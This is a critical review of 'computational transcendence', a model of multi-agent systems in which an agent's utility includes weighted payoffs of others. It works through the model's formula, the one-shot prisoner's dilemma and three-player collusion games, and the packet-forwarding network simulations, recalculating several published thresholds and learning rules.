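# Computational Transcendence: Autonomous Agents Whose Sense of Self Includes Others

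## The idea of an elastic self and how it is modelled

Computational transcendence is a method of designing software agents that take other parties' interests into account. In this field, an autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to pursue an objective, and a multi-agent system has several of them acting at once. Jayati Deshmukh and Srinath Srinivasa, computer scientists at the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore, proposed in 2022 that an agent's "sense of self" could stretch to include other agents, groups and even values. They argue that such an agent will act responsibly even though it pursues only its own interest.

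Srinivasa and Deshmukh's *AI and the Sense of Self*, a philosophical paper from January 2022, introduced the formula. Deshmukh and Srinivasa's *Computational Transcendence* (2022), published that September in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, added the name and the first network simulations. Deshmukh then wrote a doctoral thesis on the model under Srinivasa's supervision, *Computational Transcendence: A Model for Emergent Responsible Agency in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). The group's publication list, IIIT Bangalore's *Responsible Autonomy*, has ten more papers from 2023 and 2024, nearly all co-authored by Janvi Chhabra, Karthik Sama or Nikitha Adivi.

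### The problem

Describing the model requires some terms from game theory. A payoff is what an agent receives from the outside world, while utility is the value the agent places on an outcome. In economics, a rational agent picks the action with the highest utility or, when the outcome is uncertain, the highest expected utility, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A dominant choice is better for an agent than any alternative, whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

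An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the agents in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, betrayal is the dominant strategy for both players, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. With such cases in mind, Deshmukh and Srinivasa define responsible behaviour as choosing an action that serves collective welfare even though a selfish action would give the agent a higher payoff. An agent that helps others because helping has the highest payoff therefore does not qualify.

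The usual remedies are rules and penalties imposed from outside the agent. In *Paradigms of Computational Agency*, Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2021) describe rule-based agents, in which obligations specify what must hold, prohibitions specify what must not, and the agent uses its own discretion in between. Penalties alter the rewards so that the agent learns to avoid harmful actions. In the January paper, Srinivasa and Deshmukh object that these remedies leave open what an agent will do where no rule or penalty applies, and they point out that appealing to a person's conscience differs from threatening a fine. The September paper adds the practical concern that a designer would have to foresee every situation in which private gain conflicts with the common good, or else catch and correct it as it happens.

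Their alternative leaves the rules and the payoffs of the game as they are. It changes whose payoffs the agent counts.

### The model

An agent *a* has a sense of self with three parts:

S(a) = (I, d, γ)

The identity set *I* contains everything the agent identifies with. It always includes the agent itself, and it may include other agents, groups such as a nation, or abstract values, provided the designer can represent each member as a stakeholder that gains or loses from agents' actions. The semantic distance *d* is how remote the agent perceives a member to be, and the agent's distance to itself is 0. The elasticity γ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how far the agent's self extends to others. The identification weight γ^d is how much a member's payoff counts relative to the agent's own, which has a weight of 1.

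The agent's utility is then the weighted average of payoffs across its identity set:

u(a) = (1/Z) × Σ γ^d(o) × π(o), with Z = Σ γ^d(o)

Both sums run over every member *o* of the identity set, and π(o) is that member's payoff. Deshmukh and Srinivasa imagine the agent dividing one "unit" of self among the things it identifies with.

For example, an agent with γ = 0.5 might identify with one other agent and receive a payoff of 4 from an outcome that gives the other agent 10. A purely selfish agent would value this outcome at 4. If the other agent is at distance 1, its weight is 0.5 and it makes up a third of the first agent's self, whose utility is then (4 + 0.5 × 10) / 1.5 = 6. At distance 2, the weight drops to 0.25 and the share to a fifth, so the first agent's utility is (4 + 0.25 × 10) / 1.25 = 5.2.

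For a single pair of agents, only the value of γ raised to the distance matters, so γ = 0.5 at distance 2 gives the same behaviour as γ = 0.25 at distance 1. The two parameters have separate effects only when an agent has several others to rank, or when it revises one parameter and not the other. At γ = 1 distance stops mattering, since 1 raised to any power is 1, and a fully elastic agent weighs the most distant member of its identity set as heavily as itself. Dividing by Z never changes which action an agent with fixed weights prefers, but it does affect the agent's utility, which rises when the agent identifies with others who are better off than itself and falls when they are worse off. Had the other agent in the example received 1 instead of 10, identification at distance 1 would have lowered utility from 4 to 3.

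Deshmukh and Srinivasa emphasize the difference between identifying with someone and associating with them for gain. They call the latter a rational association, and it lasts only as long as it serves the agent's interest, as when a shop keeps a supplier while the prices are good. Identification makes the other's interests part of one's own. In their example, a parent may rejoice when other children of the same community or nationality do well, but feels their own child's successes much more intensely. All of these children are in the parent's identity set, with the parent's own child at a shorter distance than the others.

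The mathematics reflects the distinction between association and identification. If a supplier's good fortune benefits a shop, the benefit appears in the shop's own payoff π. A child's good fortune may not appear in the parent's payoff at all and may count only through the weight γ^d. In the later simulations, however, agents revise their distances according to what each neighbour has brought them, so an identification can weaken when it stops bringing benefits, which makes it look much like an association.

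### From self-interest to responsibility

Laid out by premises, the central argument runs like this:

- **P1:** Agents maximise their own utility.
- **P2:** An agent's utility depends on whose payoffs its self includes.
- **P3:** The self can include others.
- **P4:** An agent can settle by self-interest what its self includes.
- **Conclusion:** Responsible behaviour can arise from self-interest, and needs no separate moral rule.

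Even if one grants all four premises, the argument has a gap. The premises establish only that an agent may give others some weight, which may be too little. Suppose an action lowers the agent's own payoff by *c* and raises another agent's by *b*. The agent will take it only if γ^d × b is greater than *c*, so an agent that identifies only weakly with the other will not act unless *b* is much larger than *c*. The argument therefore needs agents to give high enough weights to the right parties, and the simulations must test whether self-interest (P4) would lead them to do so.

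Artificial agents maximise utility because somebody writes that objective for them. It is less certain that people do, and the January paper gives reasons to doubt it. Srinivasa and Deshmukh cite Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, on which people value each further gain less than the last and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They suggest that both traits have to do with the sense of self. Their own formula includes neither trait, because it averages payoffs linearly, so that the millionth unit counts as much as the first. The elastic self therefore corrects one defect of the classical model of choice but not these two.

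In the model, utility depends on what the self includes because the formula defines it that way. The more interesting claim is that identity *explains* why people value what happens to others, and "Computational Transcendence" makes this claim more confidently than its evidence supports. It cites parents, patriots and activists, along with research on social identity, and it seems safe to accept that people speak and act as if a family or a country were part of them. But a parent who sacrifices for a child might do so because the child feels like an extension of the parent, or because the parent cares about the child as a separate person. Both accounts fit the behaviour, and the formula would describe both with the same number.

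The idea that a self can include others is a psychological hypothesis when applied to people, but in a program such a self is a list of coefficients. Calling the list a "self" adds an interpretation but no further mechanism.

Probably the most serious objection to the conclusion is that the moral decision has moved into the weights. Somebody has to decide who goes into the identity set, at what distance, and with what elasticity. A delivery robot might identify strongly with the other robots in its fleet and not at all with pedestrians. It would work well with the other robots but be a danger to pedestrians, and nothing in the formula marks this as a mistake. Religion, ethnicity and country are on the paper's list of things people identify with, and loyalty to any of them can make people behave worse towards outsiders. Deshmukh and Srinivasa say they take no position on the correct distribution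 of the self. They also note that the designer of an engineered system can mandate a minimum level of elasticity for every agent, which no one can do to a human population. If the designer does this to secure good conduct, the minimum is hard to distinguish from a moral rule.

*Computational Transcendence* offers a partial answer by letting agents adjust their own distances and elasticity from experience. But the designer chooses the adjustment rule, the starting values and the list of candidates, and so still makes the moral decision, a step earlier. I think a better defence would concede that every design puts the moral decision somewhere, and argue that a handful of weights may cover situations that the writers of a rulebook never foresaw. That is a respectable engineering claim, though more modest than the claim that responsibility needs no moral input.

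The same difficulty affects how the paper places its model among theories of ethics. In the paper's summary, consequentialism judges an action by whether it has the best consequences for everyone, deontology by whether it follows a moral rule whatever the results, and virtue ethics by the good character it expresses. The paper offers computational transcendence as a fourth paradigm, on which an action "tends to be right if one's sense of self includes other stakeholders". As the words "tends to" show, this is a prediction about which agents will do right actions, whereas the first three are accounts of what makes an action right. It therefore needs a standard of rightness from elsewhere, and the paper uses collective welfare, which is a consequentialist standard. An agent with γ = 1 and everyone in its identity set maximises the average payoff of all, which is average utilitarianism with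 payoffs standing in for welfare.

### Older relatives

"Computational Transcendence" rejects altruism, the idea closest to an elastic self, with two arguments. The first is that an altruist in the prisoner's dilemma would be drawn to mutual cooperation but also to cooperating while the other player betrays it, because that outcome is best for the other player. The second is that a surgeon or pilot who gives up sleep to serve patients or passengers puts them at risk.

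The surgeon is a poor example, because a surgeon who cared only about patients and knew how tiredness affects surgery would rest. The argument from the prisoner's dilemma is sound, but it applies only to an altruist who gives no weight to its own payoff. Economists commonly use "altruist" more loosely, for anyone whose utility rises with another's welfare, and the model contains exactly that kind of altruism. Deshmukh and Srinivasa themselves note that other writers call the case of γ = 1 "rational altruism".

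The idea of giving weight to other people's gains in one's own utility is about as old as mathematical economics. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth considered a party to a contract who maximises their own utility plus a fraction of the other party's, and he called that fraction a coefficient of effective sympathy. For two agents, the identification weight γ^d is the same coefficient, apart from the division by Z, which doesn't affect the agents' choices.

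Biology has a counterpart in Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for helping relatives can spread when r × b > c, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the relative and *r* their genetic relatedness. Replacing *r* with γ^d gives the condition for a responsible action stated above, but the two conditions have different meanings. Biologists can measure relatedness and use the rule to predict which genes spread, without assuming anything about what the animal wants. The comparison also casts doubt on Srinivasa and Deshmukh's description, in the January paper, of an organism as a society of autonomous cells that cooperate because a sense of self pervades them. The cells of one body are nearly identical genetically, and biologists can explain their cooperation by that fact, without a sense of self in each cell.

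The closest match within AI is social value orientation. Psychologists devised it to measure how people divide resources between themselves and someone else, and researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, have used it to shape what their agents pursue. In one common form it is an angle: utility equals the agent's own payoff times the cosine of the angle, plus the other's payoff times the sine. The translation is exact for two agents, since the identification weight equals the tangent of the angle. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to about 27 degrees and a weight of 1 to 45. The angle can also pass 45 degrees into self-sacrifice or fall below zero into spite, where γ^d cannot follow. (The authors mention that one could model selfless agents by placing the agent further from itself than from others, and set the case aside.)

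So the utility function is an old one renamed. The proposal adds to it by splitting the weight into a trait of the agent and a relation to each other party, by letting the identity set include groups and values as well as individuals, and by suggesting that agents should revise their own weights as they go. The first two additions are mainly notational conveniences. The third is the most important, because it could lead to a new result.

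### Sympathy without commitment

Both 2022 papers name one critic of the selfish agent, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, and draw on his idea that a person is more than a ranking of options. They cite his essay *Rational Fools* (1977), which also makes a distinction that neither paper discusses and that is a fairly severe test of the model.

Sen separates sympathy from commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare, as when hearing of someone's torture makes you sick. If hearing of it does not make you feel any worse, but you think it wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen holds that action from sympathy is in an important sense egoistic, because "one is oneself pleased at others' pleasure and pained by others' pain". Commitment breaks the link between what a person chooses and what makes that person better off.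 Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the two differ in the reason for acting, not in how much welfare the actor ends up with. A committed person may well profit from the deed but would have done it anyway.

By that test, computational transcendence is a model of sympathy. An agent with an elastic self gives up payoff, which can look like commitment, but it never gives up utility. If the weight is set to zero, the agent no longer acts responsibly. Peacock quotes Sen's description of people who take note of others' interests "within their own utility", an approach Sen associates with the economist Gary Becker, and contrasts it with a concern for others that is separate from one's own utility. The formula for u(a) expresses the first kind of concern.

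A story from Sen shows a motive that this model leaves out. Two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first protests that he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since the small one is what he has got. Sen comments that the first boy would have lost nothing if his hypothetical choice had been based on sympathy, so his anger suggests that it was based on something else. If the apples have payoffs of 2 and 1, and one boy gives the other a weight of *w*, then taking the large apple is worth (2 + w) / (1 + w) to him and taking the small one is worth (1 + 2w) / (1 + w). He prefers the large apple for every weight below 1 and is indifferent at 1. An agent of this kind may make a sacrifice when the other gains more than it loses, but it won't give up the large apple out of good manners,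 because the other would gain only as much as it loses.

One could make the agent take the small apple by adding "good manners" to the identity set, as a value with its own payoffs and a large enough weight. But a modeller who can add whatever member the observed choice requires can fit any choice. Sen's term for this is "definitional egoism". If utility means only whatever a consistent agent maximises, then the selfish, the altruistic and the militant all maximise their own utility, in what Sen calls an "enchanted world of definitions". The claim that responsibility emerges from self-interest would then be true by definition and uninformative. It is substantial only if utility means the agent's real interest, and then it covers only sympathy.

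Late in the essay, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent interests, welfare, moral judgement and actual choice. Computational transcendence partly answers this complaint by separating payoff from utility, which the classical model treats as the same, but utility still has to represent welfare, moral judgement and actual choice.

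The difference between a sympathetic robot and a committed one matters when the weights can change, even to an engineer who cares only about how the robot behaves. A committed agent would keep its promise to a partner it had stopped caring about, whereas an agent with an elastic self has no reason to keep it once the partner has drifted far enough away.

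## Does identifying with others produce cooperation in simple games?

Deshmukh and Srinivasa first test the model on two games in which each player moves once and the identification weights stay fixed. The minimum weight needed for cooperation depends on what the agent expects the other player to do.

### The prisoner's dilemma at even odds

The payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own payoff first:

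| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Agent defects** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here *w* is the identification weight γ^d. When both players make the same choice, they receive the same payoff, so the agent values mutual cooperation at 6 and mutual defection at 1 for any *w*. Identification changes the agent's valuation only when the payoffs are unequal. An agent that cooperates with a defector values the result at 10w / (1 + w), and an agent that defects on a cooperator values it at 10 / (1 + w).

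To compare the two choices, Deshmukh and Srinivasa need odds for the other player's move. They "make no further assumptions" and treat all outcomes as equally probable, which means that the other player cooperates half the time:

E(cooperate) = ½ × 6 + ½ × 10w / (1 + w)

E(defect) = ½ × 10 / (1 + w) + ½ × 1

When the weight γ is 0, cooperation scores 3 and defection scores 5.5. When γ is 1, cooperation scores 5.5 and defection scores 3. The two scores are equal when γ is 1/3, where, as Srinivasa and Deshmukh note, the self is split three quarters to one quarter between the agent and the other player.

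Later papers report the result without stating the odds. In *Emergent Responsible Autonomy in Multi-Agent Systems*, Deshmukh (2023) concludes that cooperating is rational for the players even in a one-shot game. In *An Identity Based Agent Model for AI Value Alignment*, Sama, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) cite the 2022 work as an example of fostering cooperation through agents that identify with each other.

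### Best replies

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defection is dominant, so an agent doesn't need to estimate how likely the other player is to cooperate. Once the agent identifies with the other player, its best choice can depend on that likelihood. Neither 2022 paper works out the best replies, but they can be calculated from the published table, using the earlier condition that an agent helps only if w × b is greater than c.

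Against a defector, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point (it gets 0 instead of 1) and the other player gains 9 (10 instead of 1), so cooperating is better if the agent's weight on the other player's payoff exceeds 1/9. Against a cooperator, the agent loses 4 and the other player gains only 6, so the weight must exceed 2/3. If the other player is equally likely to defect or cooperate, the average loss is 2.5 and the average gain is 7.5, which gives the published threshold of 1/3.

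For two agents with the same weight, this gives:

| Weight | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibrium without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Between 1/9 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate | One exploits the other |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

So the published crossing point falls in the range where one player exploits the other. Suppose two agents each have a weight of 0.5 and think the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Each values cooperating at 4.67 and defecting at 3.83, so both cooperate and both receive 6. But an agent that knew the other was going to cooperate would value defecting at 6.67, more than the 6 it gets from cooperating. Their cooperation therefore lasts only while neither can predict the other's choice, and predicting it should be easy because both are doing the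 same calculation.

The middle range also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise, each cooperating with probability (9w − 1) / (3(1 + w)). This probability is one half only when w = 1/3, the weight at which an agent has no preference between its two choices if the other player cooperates half the time.

Apt and Schäfer's general theory of altruism in games confirms the higher threshold. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) defines the smallest multiple of the total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make an outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. In this game, that multiple is the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the resulting loss in the total, (10 − 6) / (12 − 10) = 2. A player that adds twice the total to its own payoff counts its own payoff three times and the other's twice, so the other's payoff has a weight of 2/3 relative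 to its own.

The gap between the thresholds comes from these particular payoffs. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, in which cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Both thresholds are then 1/3, and the odds make no difference. Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only when the choices that maximise the total payoff are dominant, which is a stricter standard than equilibrium. Deshmukh and Srinivasa's game meets this standard when both weights are above 2/3, whatever the odds. A designer who took the minimum weight from the published crossing would set it at half of what this game requires.

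### The exploited agent

High weights on one side are not enough for mutual cooperation. Deshmukh and Srinivasa point out that when an agent with γ = 1 meets a defector that does not identify with it, the defector receives 10 and the agent receives 0, but the agent values the outcome at 5. They write that the agent "feels" gratified by the other's success.

The agent would still rather have mutual cooperation, which it values at 6. But it prefers being exploited to mutual defection, which it values at 1, so it has no reason to stop cooperating. Willis and colleagues propose a scheme that uses the same arithmetic, but their agents sign contracts to hand over part of what they earn. An agent entitled to half of the defector's 10 would actually receive 5, whereas in computational transcendence the 5 exists only in the agent's own valuation.

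This matters for the premise that an agent can decide by self-interest what its self includes (P4). Suppose each player could choose between not identifying with the other at all and identifying fully. A player who doesn't identify always defects in this game, and one who identifies fully always cooperates, so the choice of identity has the same payoffs as the original dilemma: 6 each if both identify, 1 each if neither does, and, if only one does, 0 for that player and 10 for the other. Not identifying therefore gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other chooses.

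An agent that used utility to decide whom to identify with would choose those who exploit it over those who treat it well. Against a defector, it gets 5 by identifying and 1 by not identifying, while against a cooperator it gets 6 by identifying and 10 by not identifying. The games therefore support the claim that strong mutual identification produces cooperation, but they don't show why self-interested agents would come to identify with others. In the network simulations, Deshmukh and Srinivasa use a separate learning rule to determine how agents come to identify.

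### Collusion among three players

The other game has three players, each choosing H or T. Its payoffs depend only on how many choose T:

| Players choosing T | Each H player gets | Each T player gets | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | – | 18 | 216 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 200 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two players can collude on T at the expense of the third, but if all three choose T, they get nothing. Deshmukh and Srinivasa call H the responsible choice. To test whether loyalty to a community competes with loyalty to everyone, they let an agent identify with the "world" (all three players), its "group" (those who make the same choice), or both.

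They again treat all combinations of the others' choices as equally likely. At γ = 0, H averages 5 and T averages 5.25. At γ = 1, for an agent that identifies with both group and world, H averages 10.83 and T about 9.92. The paper does not specify how to calculate a group's payoff, but summing the payoffs of all members, including the agent, for both the group and the world reproduces these figures. The agent's own payoff then counts three times, a fellow group member's twice and an outsider's once, so even a fully elastic agent is not impartial.

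On these averages, identifying with the world works better than identifying with the group. H overtakes T at γ = 1/9 for an agent that identifies with the world alone, at distance 1, and at γ = 1/3 for one that identifies with the group alone. According to the paper, once the world is in the identity set, it does not matter how closely the agent identifies with its community, because the area under each curve is the same whether the world or the community is closer.

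Recalculating the curves does not support this. H overtakes T at γ of about 0.11 when the world is closer and about 0.21 when the group is closer. The areas under the H curve are about 8.7 and 8.2, respectively. The published area of 0.292 is one twentieth of the curve's rise from γ = 0 to γ = 1, and distance does not affect the curve at either endpoint.

### Why identification does not prevent collusion

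H is not the dominant strategy for an individual player, although Computational Transcendence says it is. A player facing one H and one T gets 10 from T and only 6 from H. The paper's averages also rule it out, because H scores below T at γ = 0, which a dominant strategy could not do. If players don't randomise, the game has four equilibria: all three players choosing H (HHH), and each of the three possible collusions.

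The collusions remain equilibria at every γ. For an agent with γ = 1 that identifies with the world alone, joining a colluder yields (10 + 22) / 2 = 16 and refusing yields (6 + 13) / 2 = 9.5. The advantage of joining grows from 4 at γ = 0 to 6.5, so identification makes collusion more attractive. If the agent identifies with the group alone, the figures are 15 and 9. The third player also has no reason to switch to T, because everyone would then get 0.

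Identifying with individuals would not help either. If the agent refuses to join, it loses 4, the would-be partner loses 9, and the third player gains 4. Even an agent that gave the third player's payoff the same weight as its own, and the partner's none, would only be indifferent between joining and refusing.

This is because one player cannot restore HHH alone. A colluder who switches to H leaves the partner as the only T player, which lowers both the sum and the product. Whenever a single player can raise its own payoff by switching, the switch also raises the sum and the product. A player who knows the others' choices therefore never faces a responsible choice in the paper's sense, since the action that serves collective welfare is also best for the player's own payoff. The apparent conflict at γ = 0 is the 0.25-point difference between 5 and 5.25, and it comes from the assumed odds.

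### Sum or product

HHH and collusion conflict when two players can agree to switch together. The difference between adding and multiplying payoffs matters here, because an agent that identifies with the world adds up everyone's payoffs, and collusion has the higher sum, 22 against 18. If two such agents switch from HHH to T, each gains 4 in utility at every γ. The third player's payoff falls from 6 to 2, but at γ = 1 it values both outcomes at 12, so this victim is also indifferent between them.

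Deshmukh and Srinivasa acknowledge that collusion has the higher sum of payoffs, but they prefer the Nash bargaining metric, which multiplies the payoffs and so penalises inequality. On this metric, HHH scores 216 and collusion scores 200. Their agents are therefore maximising a different quantity from the one used to assess them. If outcomes are judged by the sum, Apt and Schäfer's measure for this game is 0, because the best outcome is already an equilibrium among selfish players and identification isn't needed to reach it.

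Including the product in the agent's utility as the world's payoff would solve part of the problem. If the weight w on that payoff were 1/4 or more, two players at HHH would have no reason to start colluding, because 6 + 216w would be at least as large as 10 + 200w. But an agent would still join a player who had already chosen T, since the product is 200 if it joins and 36 if it refuses.

The result of multiplying payoffs also depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every payoff changes no best reply when the agent sums payoffs, but when it multiplies them, collusion comes out ahead by 363 to 343. Bargaining theory handles this by measuring payoffs relative to what the parties would get if they failed to agree. The authors could defend their zero point by treating the outcome where all three choose T as that fallback, but they don't make this argument.

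Three collusions are also equally good when judged by the players' total payoff, and nothing about the players determines who should be left out. Willis and colleagues describe the same problem in *Too Many Cooks in Prison*, a game where the total is highest when two of three players cooperate and one defects. Because the players are interchangeable, sharing rewards equally can't make any one of the best outcomes dominant. The players need either a signal that tells each of them its role or an advance agreement on roles, backed by unequal transfers.

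### Learning agents

Evidence from more complicated games suggests that the basic effect is real. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents in simulated worlds where they moved around and gathered food. Each agent kept a share of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. It therefore maximised a quantity with the same form as u(a) when everyone else is at the same distance, although these agents learned from what the others did instead of assuming odds.

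The researchers started with agents trained to be selfish and gradually increased the weight each agent gave the others. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents strip a patch bare. The group's total reward averaged 295 when each agent gave the others a weight of 1/3, and 540 at a weight of 0.4. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, full cooperation needed a weight of 0.5. Agents that had not first learned to be selfish cooperated at slightly lower weights, though more slowly, so the agents' expectations of one another seem to have mattered here too.

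In a third world, about mushrooms, sharing did not raise the players' total payoff. The total was highest when one player defected, similar to the collusion game, where the highest total also comes from an unequal outcome.

In one Clean Up run, an agent became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples and lived on its share of what the others picked. An agent with an elastic self might also clean full-time, but it would receive nothing for it.

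## Simulated networks: learning whom to identify with

In the network simulations of *Computational Transcendence*, agents revise their identification weights from experience, whereas the designer fixes these weights in the one-shot games. Deshmukh describes the agents as "intrinsically and autonomously deciding" whom to identify with and how much, so the simulations test the premise that self-interest can determine what a self includes (P4).

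Deshmukh and Srinivasa simulate a random network of 100 agents that pass packets of data for one another. In each round, called an epoch, 200 packets travel from a source through one intermediary to a destination, and the program picks all three agents at random.

### The forwarding game

The intermediary can forward a packet or drop it. Forwarding costs the intermediary 1 and gives the source 10. Dropping costs the intermediary nothing, but the source loses 10. The source therefore has 20 at stake, twenty times the cost of helping. If *w* is the intermediary's identification weight on the source, its two options are worth:

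E(forward) = (10w − 1) / (1 + w)

E(drop) = −10w / (1 + w)

The agent does not always take the better option. A softmax function turns the two values into probabilities, and with two options the result depends only on the difference between them:

P(forward) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), with D = (20w − 1) / (1 + w)

The table gives the resulting probabilities, along with those for a harder game in which forwarding costs 10:

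| Weight | Forwarding costs 1 | Forwarding costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 71% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 99% |

All distances start at 1, so the weight is initially γ. Deshmukh and Srinivasa ran the simulation with γ from 0.1 to 1 and found that forwarding rises rapidly and levels off near 100%. The middle column shows the same pattern without any network or learning. By their own analysis, forwarding is worthwhile once the weight reaches the cost divided by twice the value of delivery, which is 0.05 here, and they remark that a small level of transcendence is enough when the cost is small. Unlike the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma, this one doesn't depend on what others are expected to do. Most of the "emergent" cooperation is therefore one agent's response to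 payoffs in which the cost of helping is very small.

The percentages also depend on the units used for payoffs. If delivery were worth 1 and forwarding cost 0.1, the ratio between them would be the same and a strict utility maximiser would make the same choices. But at a weight of 0.5, the softmax agent would then forward only 65% of packets.

The cost of forwarding also varies with the agent's accumulated profit or loss. To represent other loads, such as a draining battery, Deshmukh and Srinivasa add to the base cost 1% of the difference between the agent's accumulated costs and its accumulated utility. An agent that is 100 units in profit therefore forwards for free, and even a completely selfish agent then forwards half of what it receives. If the tallies carry over between epochs, an agent could reach that profit with about eleven successful deliveries of its own packets. Some of the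 cooperation may therefore come from accumulated profit and not from identification.

### Revising distance

After each epoch, an agent revises its distance to every neighbour. For each neighbour *s* it keeps a tally U(s) of the utility from their dealings and a tally C(s) of the costs. It then computes:

Δd(s) = e^U(s) / Σ e^|U| − e^C(s) / Σ e^C

new d(s) = old d(s) − 0.01 × Δd(s)

The sums run over all the agent's neighbours. A neighbour moves closer if it accounts for a larger share of the utility than of the costs, and farther away if it accounts for a smaller share.

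The exponentials exaggerate small differences. Suppose an agent has two neighbours with equal costs, one with a utility tally of 20 and the other with 10. The first neighbour's share of the utility is 99.995%, so its distance falls from 1 to 0.995 while the other's rises to 1.005. The agent becomes more distant from the second neighbour, despite having gained from it, because it gained more from the first.

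The rule also prevents an agent's average distance to its neighbours from ever falling, because the cost shares add up to 1 and the utility shares add up to at most 1 (less if any tally is negative). An agent can still learn to favour some neighbours over others.

Deshmukh and Srinivasa stop the learning when changes fall below 0.01. But each Δd lies between −1 and 1, so no distance can change by as much as 0.01 in an epoch. If the threshold applied to each distance separately, learning would end after one epoch. Presumably the program adds up the changes across the network, or its settings differ from the published ones.

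### Does identification become a bargain?

Once weights follow returns, identifying with others is hard to distinguish from associating with them for gain. If the tally U counted only what an agent had actually received, the agent would be like a shop that regularly reviews its suppliers and cares less about those that have been less useful. It would change its distances slowly and, between reviews, help others without considering what it would get back, but good business relationships also work that way.

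The published rule is less purely commercial, because U includes virtual utility. Each time an agent forwards a packet, it adds 10w, the agent's share of the source's gain, to the source's tally. Suppose an agent with w = 0.8 forwards three packets for a neighbour that drops two of the agent's own. The tally is 3 × 8 − 2 × 10 = 4, which is positive even though the agent's own utility has fallen by 20 from the dropped packets and by 3 from forwarding.

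This avoids the bargain but weakens the argument from self-interest. Virtual utility exists only because the agent already identifies with its neighbour, so the identification supplies part of its own justification, and the agent's real interest no longer determines the weights. It would if only real returns counted, but identification would then become a kind of association. In either case, if γ starts at 0, the weight is 0 at any positive distance, and revising distances changes nothing.

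A later version of the learning rule is more transactional. *Modeling Application Scenarios for Responsible Autonomy using Computational Transcendence* (Deshmukh, Adivi and Srinivasa, 2023) gives pseudocode in which an agent's distance to a neighbour falls in proportion to that neighbour's share of the agent's total payoff, including virtual utility, with no separate term for costs. The formula also fails when the agent's total payoff is negative. If the total is −50 and one neighbour accounts for −40, that neighbour's share is +0.8, so the agent moves closer to the neighbour responsible for most of its loss.

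### Revising elasticity

In another set of simulations, agents also revise γ. Once the distances have settled, each agent compares the net utility it has received from its neighbours, u_R, with the net utility they have received from it, u_G. It then updates its elasticity:

Δγ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_R − u_G)))

new γ = old γ + λ × Δγ

Here λ is a learning rate. The distances settle again under the new γ, and the cycle repeats until the changes in γ are small. Deshmukh and Srinivasa reason that agents will be more inclined to identify with generous surroundings.

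The published formula can never reduce γ, because the sigmoid function is always positive, so it does not balance generosity against exploitation. An agent that receives 5 more than it gives gets an increment of 0.993 times the learning rate. The multiplier is 0.5 for an agent that breaks even and 0.007 for one that gives 5 more than it receives, so exploitation can slow the growth of γ almost to nothing.

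The process also would not settle on its own. Everything one agent receives in these tallies is given by another, so u_R and u_G have the same total across the network. At least one agent therefore always receives at least as much as it gives, and its γ keeps rising by at least half a step until it reaches the maximum of 1. Subtracting 0.5 from the sigmoid would fix the rule. Agents that gave more than they received would then become less elastic, and the network would have no built-in upward drift.

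Networks that started with a low γ settled at an average of around 0.6, with considerable variation among agents, while those that started higher settled higher and varied less. If the program follows the published formula, these figures reflect where a one-way process stopped. They also don't look like the "optimal level of transcendence" that the agents are meant to discover, since an optimum should not depend on where the search began. Forwarding reached almost 100% from every starting value, but at the base cost any weight above about 0.4 is enough to produce this.

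Later work by the group often sets elasticity by hand. In *The Triad of Identity, Trust and Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2026) simulated 25 agents repeatedly playing the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the 2022 game. When they drew γ from between 0.05 and 0.35, both players cooperated in 22% of games. Mutual cooperation rose to 64% in the middle range and 83% when γ was between 0.65 and 0.95. The study did not test whether agents would become elastic on their own.

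### Adversaries

To test resilience, Deshmukh and Srinivasa replaced 20% of the agents with adversaries, which identify with nobody and incur a cost only when sending their own packets. They put the adversaries at the best-connected nodes, fixed γ for everyone else and let distances adjust. At every level of γ, the other agents ended up further from the adversaries than from one another. The ratio of forwarded to dropped packets was, in the paper's words, "not significantly affected".

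That last finding must mainly concern the cooperators' willingness to forward. If intermediaries are picked at random and a fifth of them drop everything, the network can deliver at most about 80% of its packets. The adversaries' positions may also matter less than they seem to, because choosing intermediaries at random sends no extra traffic to well-connected agents.

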